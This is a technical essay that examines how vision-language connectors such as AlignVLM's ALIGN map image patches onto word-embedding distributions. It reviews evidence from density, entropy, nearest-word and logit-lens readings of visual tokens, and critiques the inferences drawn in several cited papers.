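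Masry and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the pattern. White space separates paragraphs, tables and sections much as punctuation separates parts of a sentence. White space is also rarely needed to answer a question, and language models may pay less specific attention to common tokens such as punctuation. If so, commas would be convenient tokens for representing patches that the model can mostly ignore.

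The association between blank patches and punctuation may instead come from ALIGN's scoring layer, which starts as a copy of the layer that predicts the next token. That layer may favour frequent tokens for almost any input that lacks a strong signal, such as a blank patch, and punctuation marks are among the most frequent tokens in text. Running blank images through ALIGN early in training and again at the end would show whether the connector learned the association or started with it.

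On this evidence, white patches don't map onto the comma token alone. If half the patches in the 100 documents were white, a token with an average weight above 0.024 on white patches would average above 0.0118 over all patches, even if the other patches gave it no weight. Masry and colleagues don't report the share of white patches, so the table shows the limit for several possible shares.

| White share of all patches | Highest possible average weight of one token among white patches | Fewest tokens needed to hold all their weight |
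|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.118 | 9 |
| 25% | 0.047 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 43 |
| 75% | 0.016 | 64 |

For typical pages, which are largely blank, the white patches as a group must therefore spread their weight over dozens of tokens. Each white patch might put weight on many punctuation marks, or different white patches might favour different marks. The printed grids don't show which, because they list tokens without weights. A cell marked with a comma and a full stop could have 45% of its weight on each, or only 2%.

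If white patches make up three quarters of a page, they supply three quarters of the weight in the patch-averaged distribution, so a token that received 4% of the weight on the printed patches and none elsewhere would average only 1%. Averaging white and printed patches separately would be more useful and would show how much of the density comes from mixing them.

### Does ALIGN favour common words?

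Masry and colleagues suggest, based on the "Garden" and "Llanongan" misreadings, that ALIGN favours common tokens. They think more relevant training data might reduce such errors. A connector that concentrates on 3,400 tokens could plausibly have this weakness, particularly if most of those tokens are common.

The misreadings are weak evidence for it, though. Masry and colleagues selected them by hand from the test with partly covered text. The model in that test also had a different final training stage, which mixed covered-text examples with the usual document data at a ratio of one to five. Masry and colleagues don't report the vocabulary distributions of the patches involved in either misreading, so the link to the connector's weights is a guess.

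Other examples in the same paper don't fit the idea well. Asked for the name of a charity, the ALIGN model correctly answered "Ardingly College Ltd.", while the MLP and Ovis models changed the unusual "Ardingly" to "Ardington". On a photograph of a credit card, the ALIGN model read "hadiah plus" as "hadia plus", which drops a letter without producing a more common English word. These are selected examples as well. A proper test would compare each connector's error rates on rare and common words. ALIGN's weights on the misread patches would show whether the error was already present in the language model's input.

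### Measuring patches one at a time

Masry and colleagues do not report the mean entropy of single patches in either version of the paper. Calculating it would take very little extra work, because ALIGN already computes every distribution needed.

In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) applied the logit lens to each token in models built on Vicuna, a frozen language model, and tracked the entropy across layers. Their values wouldn't apply to AlignVLM, whose distributions come from the connector, but their token-by-token method would.

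A noise test in the November 2025 version of the AlignVLM paper gives an indirect hint about how much patches differ. Masry and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the encoder's features and compared each connector's outputs before and after. The cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) was 0.0036 for ALIGN and 0.3938 for an MLP, which correspond to angles of about 5 and 53 degrees. The average benchmark score fell by 1.67 points with ALIGN and by 25.54 with the MLP.

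On the paper's discussion page, a reader asked how any visual information could survive so much noise. One possible answer is that ALIGN's visual tokens all point in nearly the same direction. This would happen if they were averages over many of the same embeddings, because they would share a large common part, and noise would then change their direction very little. But the distance would also be small for one-hot patches if noise rarely changed which word ranked first. The 0.0036 change caused by noise could be compared with the typical distance between the visual tokens of two different patches. If that distance is 0.3, the change is negligible, but if it is 0.005, the change is nearly as large as the differences that carry the image's content.

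Outsiders can't easily measure single-patch entropy in the original system, since the project page lists the code as "Coming Soon". A reader on the discussion page has posted an independent version, which adds an ALIGN module to the small open model SmolVLM and trains it on roughly 300,000 images. Someone could take the measurement on that version, although a connector trained on so much less data may distribute its weights differently.

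All the published figures also come from documents and from models that combine Llama 3 with SigLIP. Documents are unusual images, with large blank areas and a limited set of shapes that recur on every page. Masry and colleagues also trained ALIGN on Mammoth-VL, a dataset of general images and instructions, and report that it beat an MLP on every benchmark they tried, but they haven't published a vocabulary distribution for that model. The model could use far more than 3,400 tokens for photographs, and it's unclear whether it treats a clear sky the way the document model treats a blank margin.

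## Why the distributions are dense

Masry and colleagues explain the density by pointing out that the vocabulary has 128,000 separate tokens, while the encoder's features are continuous and can take far more values. They conclude that one token, or a few, can't represent what a patch contains. One token per patch is indeed too few, but it doesn't follow from the number of possible features that a few tokens are too few. Nobody has published the density of AlignVLM's single patches, so Masry and colleagues are explaining something still unmeasured.

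### How many words a patch needs

A connector that gave every patch a one-hot distribution could produce only 128,000 different visual tokens, or about 17 bits per patch. A 14×14-pixel colour patch has 588 numbers with 256 possible values each, or 4,704 bits. A model can ignore much of that, but 17 bits is very little for the colour, texture and edges in a patch, plus whatever the encoder adds from the patch's surroundings.

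With two words and continuous weights, the limit disappears. The visual token

v = w × e_cat + (1 − w) × e_dog

is different for every w between 0 and 1, so "cat" and "dog" alone give infinitely many vectors. In the mathematical sense of cardinality, a line segment has as many points as a space with thousands of dimensions. Cardinality therefore can't explain why a patch would need more than two words.

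Two words do fall short in another way, because changing w only moves the visual token along a line. Suppose patches vary independently in brightness and hue. Representing both requires an area, such as the triangle formed by three words. In general, k words allow k − 1 independent directions of change. If the visual tokens fill a region with m independent directions, most of them need at least m + 1 words for an exact description. Using different word pairs for different patches doesn't help, because the vocabulary has finitely many pairs, and finitely many line segments can't fill an area.

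The useful quantity is therefore the number of directions in which patches vary. It can't exceed the length of the encoder's feature vectors and is probably much lower, since features tend to vary together. A principal component analysis of AlignVLM's visual tokens would give a rough estimate. If 200 directions accounted for nearly all the variation, an exact description could need about 201 words, though fewer might approximate it well.

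In this form, the argument also predicts that patches that barely vary need few tokens. White patches look almost alike, yet on a typical page they must, as a group, spread their weight over dozens of tokens. The encoder may add enough information about nearby print to make them differ. If it doesn't, something other than the richness of the patch must explain the spread.

Ordinary models also have patches that barely vary from image to image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that about 40% of the visual tokens in LLaVA 1.5 are nearly independent of the image. For one group of these tokens, taken from 1,000 random images, the cosine similarity between images was above 0.99, so a single fixed vector would be enough to represent the whole group.

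### One vector, many distributions

The language model receives only the weighted sum v, and many different sets of weights produce the same v. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, v has 3,072 numbers, so fixing it imposes 3,072 equations on the weights. Requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. With 128,000 weights and 3,073 equations, the weights can change in at least 124,927 independent directions without changing v. A softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid distribution.

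By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set of points in D dimensions is a weighted average of at most D + 1 of them. A description therefore never needs more than 3,073 tokens for the 3-billion-parameter model, or 4,097 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

The earlier four-word example shows how the proof works. Its embeddings were (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (−1, 0) for "grass" and (0, −1) for "sky". The embeddings of "cat" and "grass" add up to (0, 0), and so do those of "dog" and "sky". Moving equal amounts of weight from "dog" and "sky" to "cat" and "grass", or the other way around, therefore doesn't change v.

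| Weights for v = (0.51, 0.21) | cat | dog | grass | sky | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.7 |
| After moving weight to "cat" and "grass" | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0 | 2.4 |
| After moving weight to "dog" and "sky" | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.14 | 2.7 |

Each trade continues until some weight reaches zero, which leaves three words for a vector in two dimensions. In a larger vocabulary, a trade like this is possible whenever more than D + 1 tokens have weight. Each trade removes at least one token, so repeating the process leaves at most D + 1.

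The choice can change the meaning as well as the number of words. The vector (0, 0) can be described as an even split over all four words, as half "cat" and half "grass", or as half "dog" and half "sky". The last two descriptions share no words.

A dense distribution can therefore result from how ALIGN describes a vector, even if the vector also has a shorter description. It is uncertain how much shorter that description could be, because a typical point inside the hull needs 3,073 tokens for an exact description, which is hardly sparse. The weights can vary much less for points near a corner of the hull. If the embedding of "cat" is a corner, its only description is one-hot, and a vector very close to it must have most of its weight on "cat" or on tokens with nearly the same embedding. So a distribution spread over many dissimilar words shows that the visual token isn't a near-copy of one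 word.

The number of free directions also depends on the size of the vocabulary. When Masry and colleagues reduced the connector to about 3,400 tokens, that number fell from about 124,900 to about 330. A hull with volume in all 3,072 dimensions needs at least 3,073 corners, so 3,400 is only slightly above the minimum. This may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that the connector mainly needs enough variety among its embeddings.

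### Layer normalisation before the softmax

ALIGN's second layer normalisation gives every patch's scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, leaving aside any learned scale and shift. The connector therefore can't sharpen a distribution by multiplying all the scores by a constant, so a sharp peak has to come from the pattern of the scores.

The table gives the consequences for four patterns. The numbers are derived from the formula and don't come from measurements of ALIGN.

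| Pattern of the normalised scores | Largest weight | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | about 0.0004 | about 78,000 |
| Bell curve, plus one token at 12.3 | about 0.5 | about 560 |
| 3,400 tokens at 6.05, all others at −0.17 | about 0.0003 | about 5,600 |
| One token at 358, all others equal | 1.00 | 1 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 128,000 is typically about 4.4, which gives that token almost no weight. A token would need a score of about 12.3 to receive half the weight. The normalisation allows such a score, and even a one-hot distribution, but bell-shaped scores won't produce one by chance. The second row also shows that the effective number can be high even when a patch has an obvious first choice, because the other half of the weight is spread over so many tokens.

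Published figures rule out the plain bell curve for the trained connector. With plain bell-shaped scores, no set of 3,400 tokens could hold more than about 18% of the weight on any patch or on average, but the favoured 3,400 in AlignVLM hold at least 87.5%. The third pattern comes much closer to that share, and it leaves each of the other tokens with about 0.5 millionths of the weight, below the published limit. A bell curve with a learned scale of about 3 would also give the favoured tokens roughly the right share. So the density of AlignVLM's average isn't just the default result of normalising scores.

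If ALIGN's normalisation has a learned scale γᵢ and a learned shift βᵢ for each token, token i's final score is

zᵢ = γᵢ sᵢ + βᵢ,

where sᵢ is the normalised score. A shift of 5 multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 148, whatever the image contains. Training could use these shifts to favour the same few thousand tokens everywhere. Masry and colleagues' formula names the normalisation without specifying these parameters, so the released code would have to settle whether ALIGN has them.

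A component shared by all patches can have the same effect without any shift. Suppose the vector just before the scoring layer is c + x, where c is the same for every patch and x is specific to one. With uᵢ for the scoring layer's row for token i, the score is

uᵢ · (c + x) = uᵢ · c + uᵢ · x.

The first term favours the same tokens every time. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens at layers 26 to 28 of a language model decoded image patches as commas and words such as "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component that they attribute to a general bias towards text, patches gave words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These few examples show that a shared component can determine the top words while the patch's own content ranks lower, but they come from late hidden states and don't establish what happens in ALIGN. A simple way to run the same check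 on ALIGN would be to subtract each token's mean score over many patches, then apply the softmax again.

Comparing ALIGN with Ovis doesn't establish that layer normalisation makes the distributions dense. The Ovis connector doesn't normalise its scores, and Lu and colleagues describe its distributions as highly sparse, but the published share of weights above 0.0001 can't show that they are sparser than ALIGN's. Normalised bell-shaped scores over as many visual words would put only about 0.11% of the weights above that threshold, half the share in Ovis, and would still have an effective number of about 79,500. The two connectors also differ in their tables and in the images tested.

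### Averages move towards the centre

Dense weights have a geometric consequence that follows from the formula for v. Let c now be the mean of all the word embeddings, and let dᵢ = eᵢ − c be the deviation of token i from it. Because the weights sum to one,

v = c + Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ.

Suppose the deviations all have length r and are roughly at right angles to each other, as unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions tend to be. The distance from v to the centre is then about r × √(Σᵢ pᵢ²). If the weight is spread evenly over n tokens, this is r/√n.

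The last column of the table compares two visual tokens that use completely different words. It assumes that c is at right angles to the deviations and has a length of 0.3r, where 0.3 is invented for illustration.

| Words per visual token | Distance from the centre | Cosine similarity of two visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.32r | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.10r | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.03r | 0.99 |

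If two patches were each spread over 1,000 unrelated words, they would have nearly the same direction even if they shared none of those words. This could explain why noise has little effect on ALIGN's output, but there could be other explanations.

The pull toward the centre is weaker if the words are related. "Cat", "cats" and "kitten" probably deviate from the centre in similar directions, so their average keeps much of that shared deviation. Measuring each visual token's distance from the centre would therefore help distinguish a patch whose distribution is spread over near-synonyms from one whose distribution is spread over unrelated tokens, even if both distributions had the same entropy.

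Contraction also affects whether a short word list can replace a long one. Drawing k tokens at random from p and averaging their embeddings gives a vector whose typical distance from v is at most R/√k, where R is the length of the longest embedding. For a hundred draws, this bound is R/10, regardless of the number of dimensions. But if p covers thousands of unrelated words, v could be less than R/10 from the centre, and the approximation would then lose most of what distinguishes one patch from another.

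Being close together doesn't in itself destroy information, because later layers can amplify small differences. Ordinary connectors, by contrast, produce visual tokens that are much longer vectors than text tokens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that when LLaVA's visual tokens were multiplied by 0.01 before entering the language model, the early layers changed them much more, roughly as they change text tokens, and visual understanding got worse. LLaVA had learned to use long vectors, so this doesn't mean that a model can't use short ones. AlignVLM, which trained with weighted averages from the start, evidently can. The experiment suggests that a visual token's length affects how much the early layers change it.

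### Several things in one patch, or no clear thing

A patch's distribution may also be dense because of what the patch shows. A patch on the border between a dog and a sofa contains both, and "brown" and "furry" may apply as well, so all of these words are correct. A patch from the middle of the dog's side could have just as many words, but as alternatives, because the fur might belong to a dog, a cat or a rug. A vocabulary distribution doesn't distinguish these cases, since an even split between "dog" and "cat" could mean that both animals are there or that it isn't clear which one is.

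*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* provides some direct evidence that one patch can carry several attributes. The researchers used 70 images, each with one object or piece of text shrunk to fit into a single patch, and asked about the object's identity, its colour and the number of objects. The model recognised the object in only six of the 30 object images, but for five of those six it also gave the right colour and number. The researchers say that typical colours, such as yellow for a bus, can't account for the correct colour answers.

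The sample is small, and the encoder could have copied some of the object's features into neighbouring patches. Even if the result holds, it is evidence for only a handful of words per patch. "Yellow", "bus" and "one" would cover all three answers, so the result doesn't explain a distribution over thousands of tokens.

Accuracy on colour dropped sharply for other images from the same set, in which the text and its background had different colours. Wrong answers tended to name the background colour, so a patch's colour word may describe the larger area around it.

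A visual token can also carry information from distant parts of the image. Liao and colleagues found that some visual tokens from a photograph of five apples were close to the token "5". No single patch shows that number, so the encoder must have combined information from several patches. An object word, an attribute and a fact about the whole image can therefore all apply to the same visual token.

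Objects also extend over many patches. *TrimTokenator* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) argues that each text token is a distinct unit of meaning, while an area of sky becomes many similar visual tokens that together represent one concept. Its pruning results support the general claim of redundancy. LLaVA 1.5 scored 63.75 on MMBench with 192 of its 576 visual tokens, compared with 64.09 with all of them. But redundancy between patches doesn't make any one patch's distribution dense. Every patch of sky could have all its weight on "sky", which would produce many identical one-hot distributions. Redundancy leads to density only if a fragment is hard to name by itself, as a plain blue square might be.

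Researchers also disagree about what density implies. Masry and colleagues attribute it to a patch containing too much for a few words. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) interprets a related measurement in nearly the opposite way. The researchers gave a language model a single visual token, asked it to describe the content, and recorded the probability of its top word. If that probability was close to zero, they inferred that the token contained no significant visual information. That inference isn't safe in general, because having several correct words would also lower the top word's probability.

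Entropy measurements in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* support the link between dense distributions and tokens that carry little information, at least in ordinary models. The researchers call about 30% of visual tokens "dead" because they are nearly the same in every image and receive little attention. At the language model's last layer, these dead tokens had significantly higher entropy, and so denser distributions, than the other visual tokens. Removing them raised LLaVA 1.5's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

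ALIGN's distributions come from a connector rather than the last layer, so they may behave differently. A dense distribution that stays the same whatever the image contains probably carries little information, but if it changes with the content, its many small weights may be informative. Measuring the mean divergence of patches' distributions from their average, across images, would show how much they vary.

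### Comparing text and images fairly

A text token's one-hot distribution is a poor standard for density, because the token has its own row in the embedding matrix and a patch doesn't. A fairer standard is the number of other words needed to describe a word's embedding without using its own row.

*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) gives examples for Qwen 2.5 of words written as weighted sums of eight tokens. Orthogonal matching pursuit builds each sum one token at a time, choosing the token that best matches what the sum still lacks. The Portuguese word "várias" ("several") became 0.21 of "varias", 0.16 of "varios", 0.15 of "diversas" and smaller amounts of five others, including −0.08 of "Brief". The Chinese for "it is" included 0.11 of "metro".

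Even a common word can become a mixture of other tokens, with none dominant and some puzzling, when its own embedding is excluded. The method fixed the number of tokens at eight, so the examples don't show that eight are enough. Because some weights are negative, the weighted sums aren't distributions over the vocabulary. Still, the examples suggest that some of what looks peculiar about visual tokens comes from describing any vector with other words' embeddings.

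In later layers, the logit lens can give spread-out distributions for text tokens too. In "She poured the milk into the", the state at the final "the" might spread its weight over "glass", "bowl", "cup" and many other words. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) uses the entropy of such distributions at each layer to profile how a language model processes text. It also includes preliminary tests on vision transformers, but leaves a systematic comparison between kinds of data for future work. Its entropy profiles for vision transformers wouldn't settle the question for visual tokens anyway, because these tokens pass through a language model.

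A hidden state in the upper layers often represents what comes next. Krojer and colleagues found this for images of printed text as well. For one visual token that LatentLens matched to "couch", the logit lens gave "potato", presumably as the continuation of "couch potato". High entropy in these layers may therefore reflect uncertainty about the next word, even when the current word or patch is clear.

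*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* compares the entropy of different groups of visual tokens but doesn't include text tokens in that comparison. No one seems to have published a direct comparison of visual and text tokens at the same depth and read in the same way, or a sparse decomposition of both using the same word list.

The second of these would be straightforward at the input. A researcher could approximate each visual token with 8, 32 and 128 word embeddings, do the same for text tokens with each token's own row excluded, and compare the remaining errors relative to each vector's length. If the errors fell equally fast, density would mostly reflect how hard it is to describe vectors with other words. If visual tokens needed many more words for the same accuracy, that would support Masry and colleagues' explanation much better than the averaged distribution does.

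## Nearest word embeddings at the input

In models with an ordinary connector, the simplest way to interpret a visual token is to list the words whose input embeddings are closest to it. Krojer and colleagues call this method EmbeddingLens. It needs no training, and researchers have also used it on speech and on soft prompts, which are input vectors that developers train instead of writing a prompt in words.

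### Cosine similarity and dot products

Most of this work ranks the words by cosine similarity. The main alternative takes the dot product of the visual token v with each row and applies a softmax:

p = softmax(E v),

where E is the embedding matrix. The two versions can rank words differently, because the dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. The length of v is the same for every word, so it can't change the ranking, but a word with a long row can overtake words that are closer in direction. Take v = (4, 3), which has length 5, and a vocabulary of three words.

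| Token | Embedding | Length | Cosine | Dot product | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.96 | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.09 |
| the | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.70 |

The closest word to v is "dog" by cosine similarity but "the" by dot product. The row for "the" points furthest away from v, but it is twice as long. If it had length 1, its dot product would be 3.0 and "the" would come last.

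The length of v affects how the weight is spread. Doubling it raises the weight of "the" from 0.70 to 0.90. Ordinary visual tokens are much longer than text tokens, so this version tends to give them sharper distributions.

A softmax over plain cosines has the opposite problem, because no word can get more than about 7.4 (e²) times the weight of another. With 128,000 tokens, the largest possible weight is about 0.00006, even if the visual token points exactly along one row and opposite to all the others. In ordinary models, these readings are therefore more useful as rankings than as distributions.

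### ClipCap's readable and unreadable prefixes

*ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021) used the cosine version on an image-captioning system. A mapping network turned CLIP's single vector for the whole image into ten vectors, which the language model GPT-2 received as a prefix to the caption. The words closest to these vectors therefore don't correspond to individual image patches.

When Mokady and colleagues trained GPT-2 along with the mapping network, some of the words closest to the network's output vectors, such as "motorcycle", fitted the image. When they kept GPT-2 frozen, the words became "essentially unreadable", and many of the vectors were the same for different images. They suggest this happens because the mapping network also has to steer a language model that can't adapt, and makes the same adjustment for every image.

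However, this comparison changed both the mapping network and whether GPT-2 was fine-tuned. The version with a fine-tuned GPT-2 used a small MLP as its mapping network, while the version with a frozen GPT-2 used a transformer. The transformer also takes learned constants as input, which could easily produce vectors that hardly vary between images. Mokady and colleagues trained the two other combinations as well, and reading those prefixes would show which change mattered.

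The unreadable prefixes worked well. On COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, the frozen version, which produced them, scored 113.1 on CIDEr, a measure of how well captions match human ones. The version with readable prefixes scored 108.4. So a list of unrelated words doesn't imply that the vectors carry little information about the image.

### Word maps for single patches

Peng and colleagues looked up the closest word for each patch of a few example images and found "a certain correlation" between the words and what the patches show. They conclude that visual features and text embeddings lie in a similar semantic space. Their formula selects the word with the lowest cosine similarity rather than the highest, presumably by mistake.

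A list of closest words isn't enough to support that conclusion, because every vector has a closest word. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/64, or 0.016. The highest of 128,000 such cosines would be about 4.4 times that, or 0.07. A cosine of 0.2 would be far above this, but the word's direction would account for only 4% of the visual token's squared length. Real embeddings aren't random directions, so a better baseline would be to pair each patch's words with a different image and count how many still seem to fit.

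The same paper also has maps with words such as "roof" and "tree", and with commas for the background. These maps come from the extra layer that Peng and colleagues trained to imitate the model's output, so they aren't evidence about nearest embeddings. The commas resemble the punctuation that Masry and colleagues found for white patches in documents, although Peng and colleagues' examples are photographs.

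Liao and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the words closest to an MLP connector's visual features after 100, 1,000 and 2,000 steps of pretraining and again after fine-tuning. For a picture of apples, "numerous" changed to "five" and "Arts" to "Green Apple". For a picture combining a sunset silhouette with a poem, "We Plat" changed to "Shakespeare" and "Kiss" to "Wed Kiss". They infer that the connector gradually learns to place visual features near the subspace spanned by the matching words.

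A connector very likely improves during training, but these two images are weak evidence that it does so by moving its outputs closer to words. Liao and colleagues class "numerous" as meaningless, although it's a reasonable word for a bunch of apples, and "Wed Kiss" isn't clearly better than "Kiss". The last stage also trains the language model, so changes there may not come from the connector alone.

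The claim about subspaces also needs a different measurement. The embeddings of a whole vocabulary normally span the entire space, so every visual token lies in that span. A more informative finding would be that a visual token lies close to the span of a few matching words, such as "green", "apple" and "five". To test this, a researcher would project the visual token onto that span, measure what was left over, and repeat with unrelated words. Doing this for many images at each training step would show whether the alignment grows.

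### Decoding the words after changing the image

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*. They tested 21 vision-language models on images in which they varied the position, size, orientation and background of an object or an arrow. To find out why the models made mistakes, they decoded connector outputs with the dot-product version and listed the top words.

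Only some of the words were relevant to the image, and the words didn't form coherent language. The incoherence is a weak criticism, because correct words for a grid of patches, read row by row, might be "grass grass ear fur".

Fan and colleagues also report that the decoded words changed significantly when they varied the image, which they take as a sign of poor robustness. But accurate decoded words should sometimes change with the image. If a dog moves from the left of the picture to the right, the patches on the left should no longer decode to "dog". A fairer test would check whether the patches that contain the dog keep the same words as it moves.

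In a plot of the feature spaces, the connector's outputs lay well apart from the text embeddings. This is compatible with the positive reports, because visual tokens with large norms would be far from the text embeddings in Euclidean distance even if they pointed in similar directions.

Fan and colleagues interpret visual tokens as soft prompts that depend on the image. Soft prompts, like an ordinary connector's output, don't have to lie near word embeddings to work. This fits ClipCap's results, where a prefix can be unreadable and still lead to a good caption.

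They also argue that the connector loses information. They trained linear classifiers on the features before and after it, and for LLaVA 1.5 the accuracy on the direction of an arrow fell from 82.6% to 11.7%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight directions. Yet LLaVA 1.5 answered between 40% and 51% of the direction questions correctly, depending on what was varied, and its language model receives the image only through the connector. If the classifiers used comparable images, the connector's output must still contain the direction in a form that the linear classifier didn't pick up. With Qwen2-VL, accuracy on objects rose from 44.6% before the connector to 65.9% after it, so connectors don't always lower classifier accuracy.

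### Finding the patches a question is about

Han, Du and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFV*, used the same similarities for a practical purpose. They wanted to speed up vision-language models by discarding visual tokens that don't matter for the user's question. They gave each patch j the score

sⱼ = maxₖ cos(tₖ, vⱼ),

where tₖ is the input embedding of the k-th text token and vⱼ is the visual token before the first layer of the language model. A patch scores highly if it is similar to at least one token of the text.

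To check whether high scores went to relevant patches, Han and colleagues used the segmentation model SAM-2 to outline the objects named in the question. They counted a patch as relevant if the outline covered more than half of it. For LLaVA 1.5, the first relevant patch appeared higher in the ranking by similarity than in the ranking by saliency, which measures how strongly the vision encoder's summary vector attends to each patch.

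Reaching one relevant patch is easy when the object is large. If an object covers 115 of the 576 patches, a random order reaches one after about five patches on average. The benchmark scores are more convincing. Han and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked visual tokens in LLaVA-NeXT, a later model that uses up to 2,880 visual tokens. They tested it on POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the image, and on TextVQA.

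| Visual tokens kept | POPE, by similarity | POPE, by saliency | TextVQA, by similarity | TextVQA, by saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 87.11 | 85.50 | 57.47 | 59.33 |
| 288 | 86.21 | 80.00 | 54.43 | 57.57 |
| 144 | 85.12 | 72.89 | 51.57 | 55.97 |

The model scores 86.32 on POPE and 59.59 on TextVQA with all its visual tokens. On POPE, keeping only 5% of the tokens, selected by their similarity to the text, lowers the score by about one point. This result across a whole benchmark is evidence that the input embeddings of words and patches match in meaning to some extent.

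Similarity did worse than saliency on TextVQA. Han and colleagues suggest this is because patches with printed text aren't well enough aligned with text embeddings. The questions may also contribute, since a POPE question names the object to look for, while a question about what a sign says doesn't contain the words on the sign.

Unlike the others, their method fixes the word and ranks the patches. Suppose the comma has a cosine of 0.10 with every patch, and "dog" has a cosine of 0.06 with the patches that show a dog and 0.02 with the rest. The comma is then the closest word to every patch, so a word map of the image is useless. Ranking the patches by their similarity to "dog" still finds the dog, because the ranking depends only on differences between patches. Han and colleagues could therefore have gotten their good results on POPE even if the lists of closest words were unreadable.

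The choice of measure also has a different effect when a researcher ranks patches for a given word, because the length of the word's embedding row is constant while the length of the visual token varies. Han and colleagues found that the dot product produced large outliers, while cosine similarity was more even. A few unusually long visual tokens would cause this pattern.

### Why the reports disagree

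The similarity measure can't be the whole explanation, because Mokady and colleagues got both readable and unreadable words with cosine similarity. Fan and colleagues got their less favourable results with dot products, which may have ranked irrelevant words higher if those words had long embedding vectors. However, they didn't compare these results with cosine similarity on the same visual tokens.

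Selected examples probably explain some of the optimism. Peng et al. and Liao et al. support their claims with illustrations and don't report how often a patch's closest words fit. If the closest words fit only a fifth of the patches in a 576-patch image, there would still be about 115 patches to choose examples from.

The choice of language model matters. Krojer and colleagues used the same training setup for every model, sampled patches at random and found the nearest words by cosine similarity. The share of visual tokens with meaningful neighbours still ranged from under 20% with Qwen2 to 34–62% with OLMo, with Llama 3 in between. All of these language models were frozen, so freezing alone doesn't make the words unreadable, although ClipCap's results might suggest that it does.

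It's less clear why the language models differ so much. One possibility is that all patches share a component, as in the late hidden states that decoded as commas. If a few rows of Qwen2's embedding matrix happen to point along that component, they would rank above the words that fit, even with cosine similarity. Subtracting the average visual token before the comparison would test this. If that made Qwen2's nearest words much more readable, the low share would mostly be due to the comparison method. If it didn't, Qwen2's connectors probably place visual tokens in directions that its input embeddings don't describe well.

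## The logit lens on visual tokens, layer by layer

With the logit lens, a researcher can follow a visual token through every layer of the language model and see when, if ever, it starts to decode to a sensible word. Comparing the token with word embeddings describes it only at the model's input.

### The formula and its origin

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in August 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about the language model GPT-2. nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output calculation to hidden states from earlier layers and found that the resulting distributions made intuitive sense. With h_l for the hidden state at one position after layer l, and U for the unembedding matrix, the formula is

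p_l = softmax(h_l U).

Most models normalise the final hidden state before multiplying it by U, and implementations of the lens usually do the same at every layer. This removes most of the effect of a vector's length, so the unusual length of visual tokens doesn't automatically give them sharp distributions. In a model with tied weights, applying the lens to the connector's output is the same as the dot-product reading at the input, apart from normalisation.

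The lens can work because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it:

h_l = h_{l−1} + a_l + f_l,

where a_l comes from attention and f_l from the feed-forward network. Leaving normalisation aside, a word's score at any layer is therefore a running total of what the input and all the layers so far have contributed. The numbers below are invented, for a patch of a plate and a vocabulary of three tokens.

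| Running total after | plate | white | comma | Weight of "plate" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | comma |
| Early layers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.21 | comma |
| Middle layers | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | plate |
| Late layers | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0.12 | comma |

The score for "plate" is highest after the late layers, even though its weight is lowest there. So a word can disappear from the top of the list without the model losing any information about it.

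The lens also assumes that every layer represents a word in the same direction as the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this assumption often fails in text models. The lens gave implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and even where it seemed to work, features drifted between layers, which made the results hard to interpret. An early layer with unreadable lens output may therefore still contain the information in a form that U can't decode.

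### Why it's surprising that patches decode to words

When a language model trains on text, the loss scores its prediction at every position. The upper layers learn to move each hidden state toward the unembedding vector of the next token, and the lens shows that movement in progress. The usual loss for a vision-language model scores only the tokens of the answer:

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | image, question, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

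where t₁ to tₙ are the answer's tokens. The model also computes an output at each image position, but nothing in this loss depends on what it is. Peng and colleagues' extra loss on image positions is an exception. Neo and colleagues call it surprising that the lens works on vision-language models at all.

A patch's hidden state can affect the answer only through attention from later positions. No attention follows the last layer, so a visual token's final state affects neither the answer nor the ordinary training loss. The model therefore can't directly use a word decoded from that state with the lens, although the same content may have been useful a few layers earlier.

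The lens works anyway, most likely because the language model processes patches with weights it learned from text. Those weights move hidden states toward output words, and may do the same to patches. Neo and colleagues suggest something similar, citing earlier work on how the layers of text models build up a prediction by promoting related words.

### Following a plate through the layers

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) sampled five of LLaVA 1.6's visual tokens from the part of a photograph that shows a plate and listed the top word for each token at every layer. The words from the early layers were uninformative. From the middle layers onward, the tokens decoded to "plate", "white" and "round", which are the object's name, colour and shape. These words can't have come from the question, because it comes after the image.

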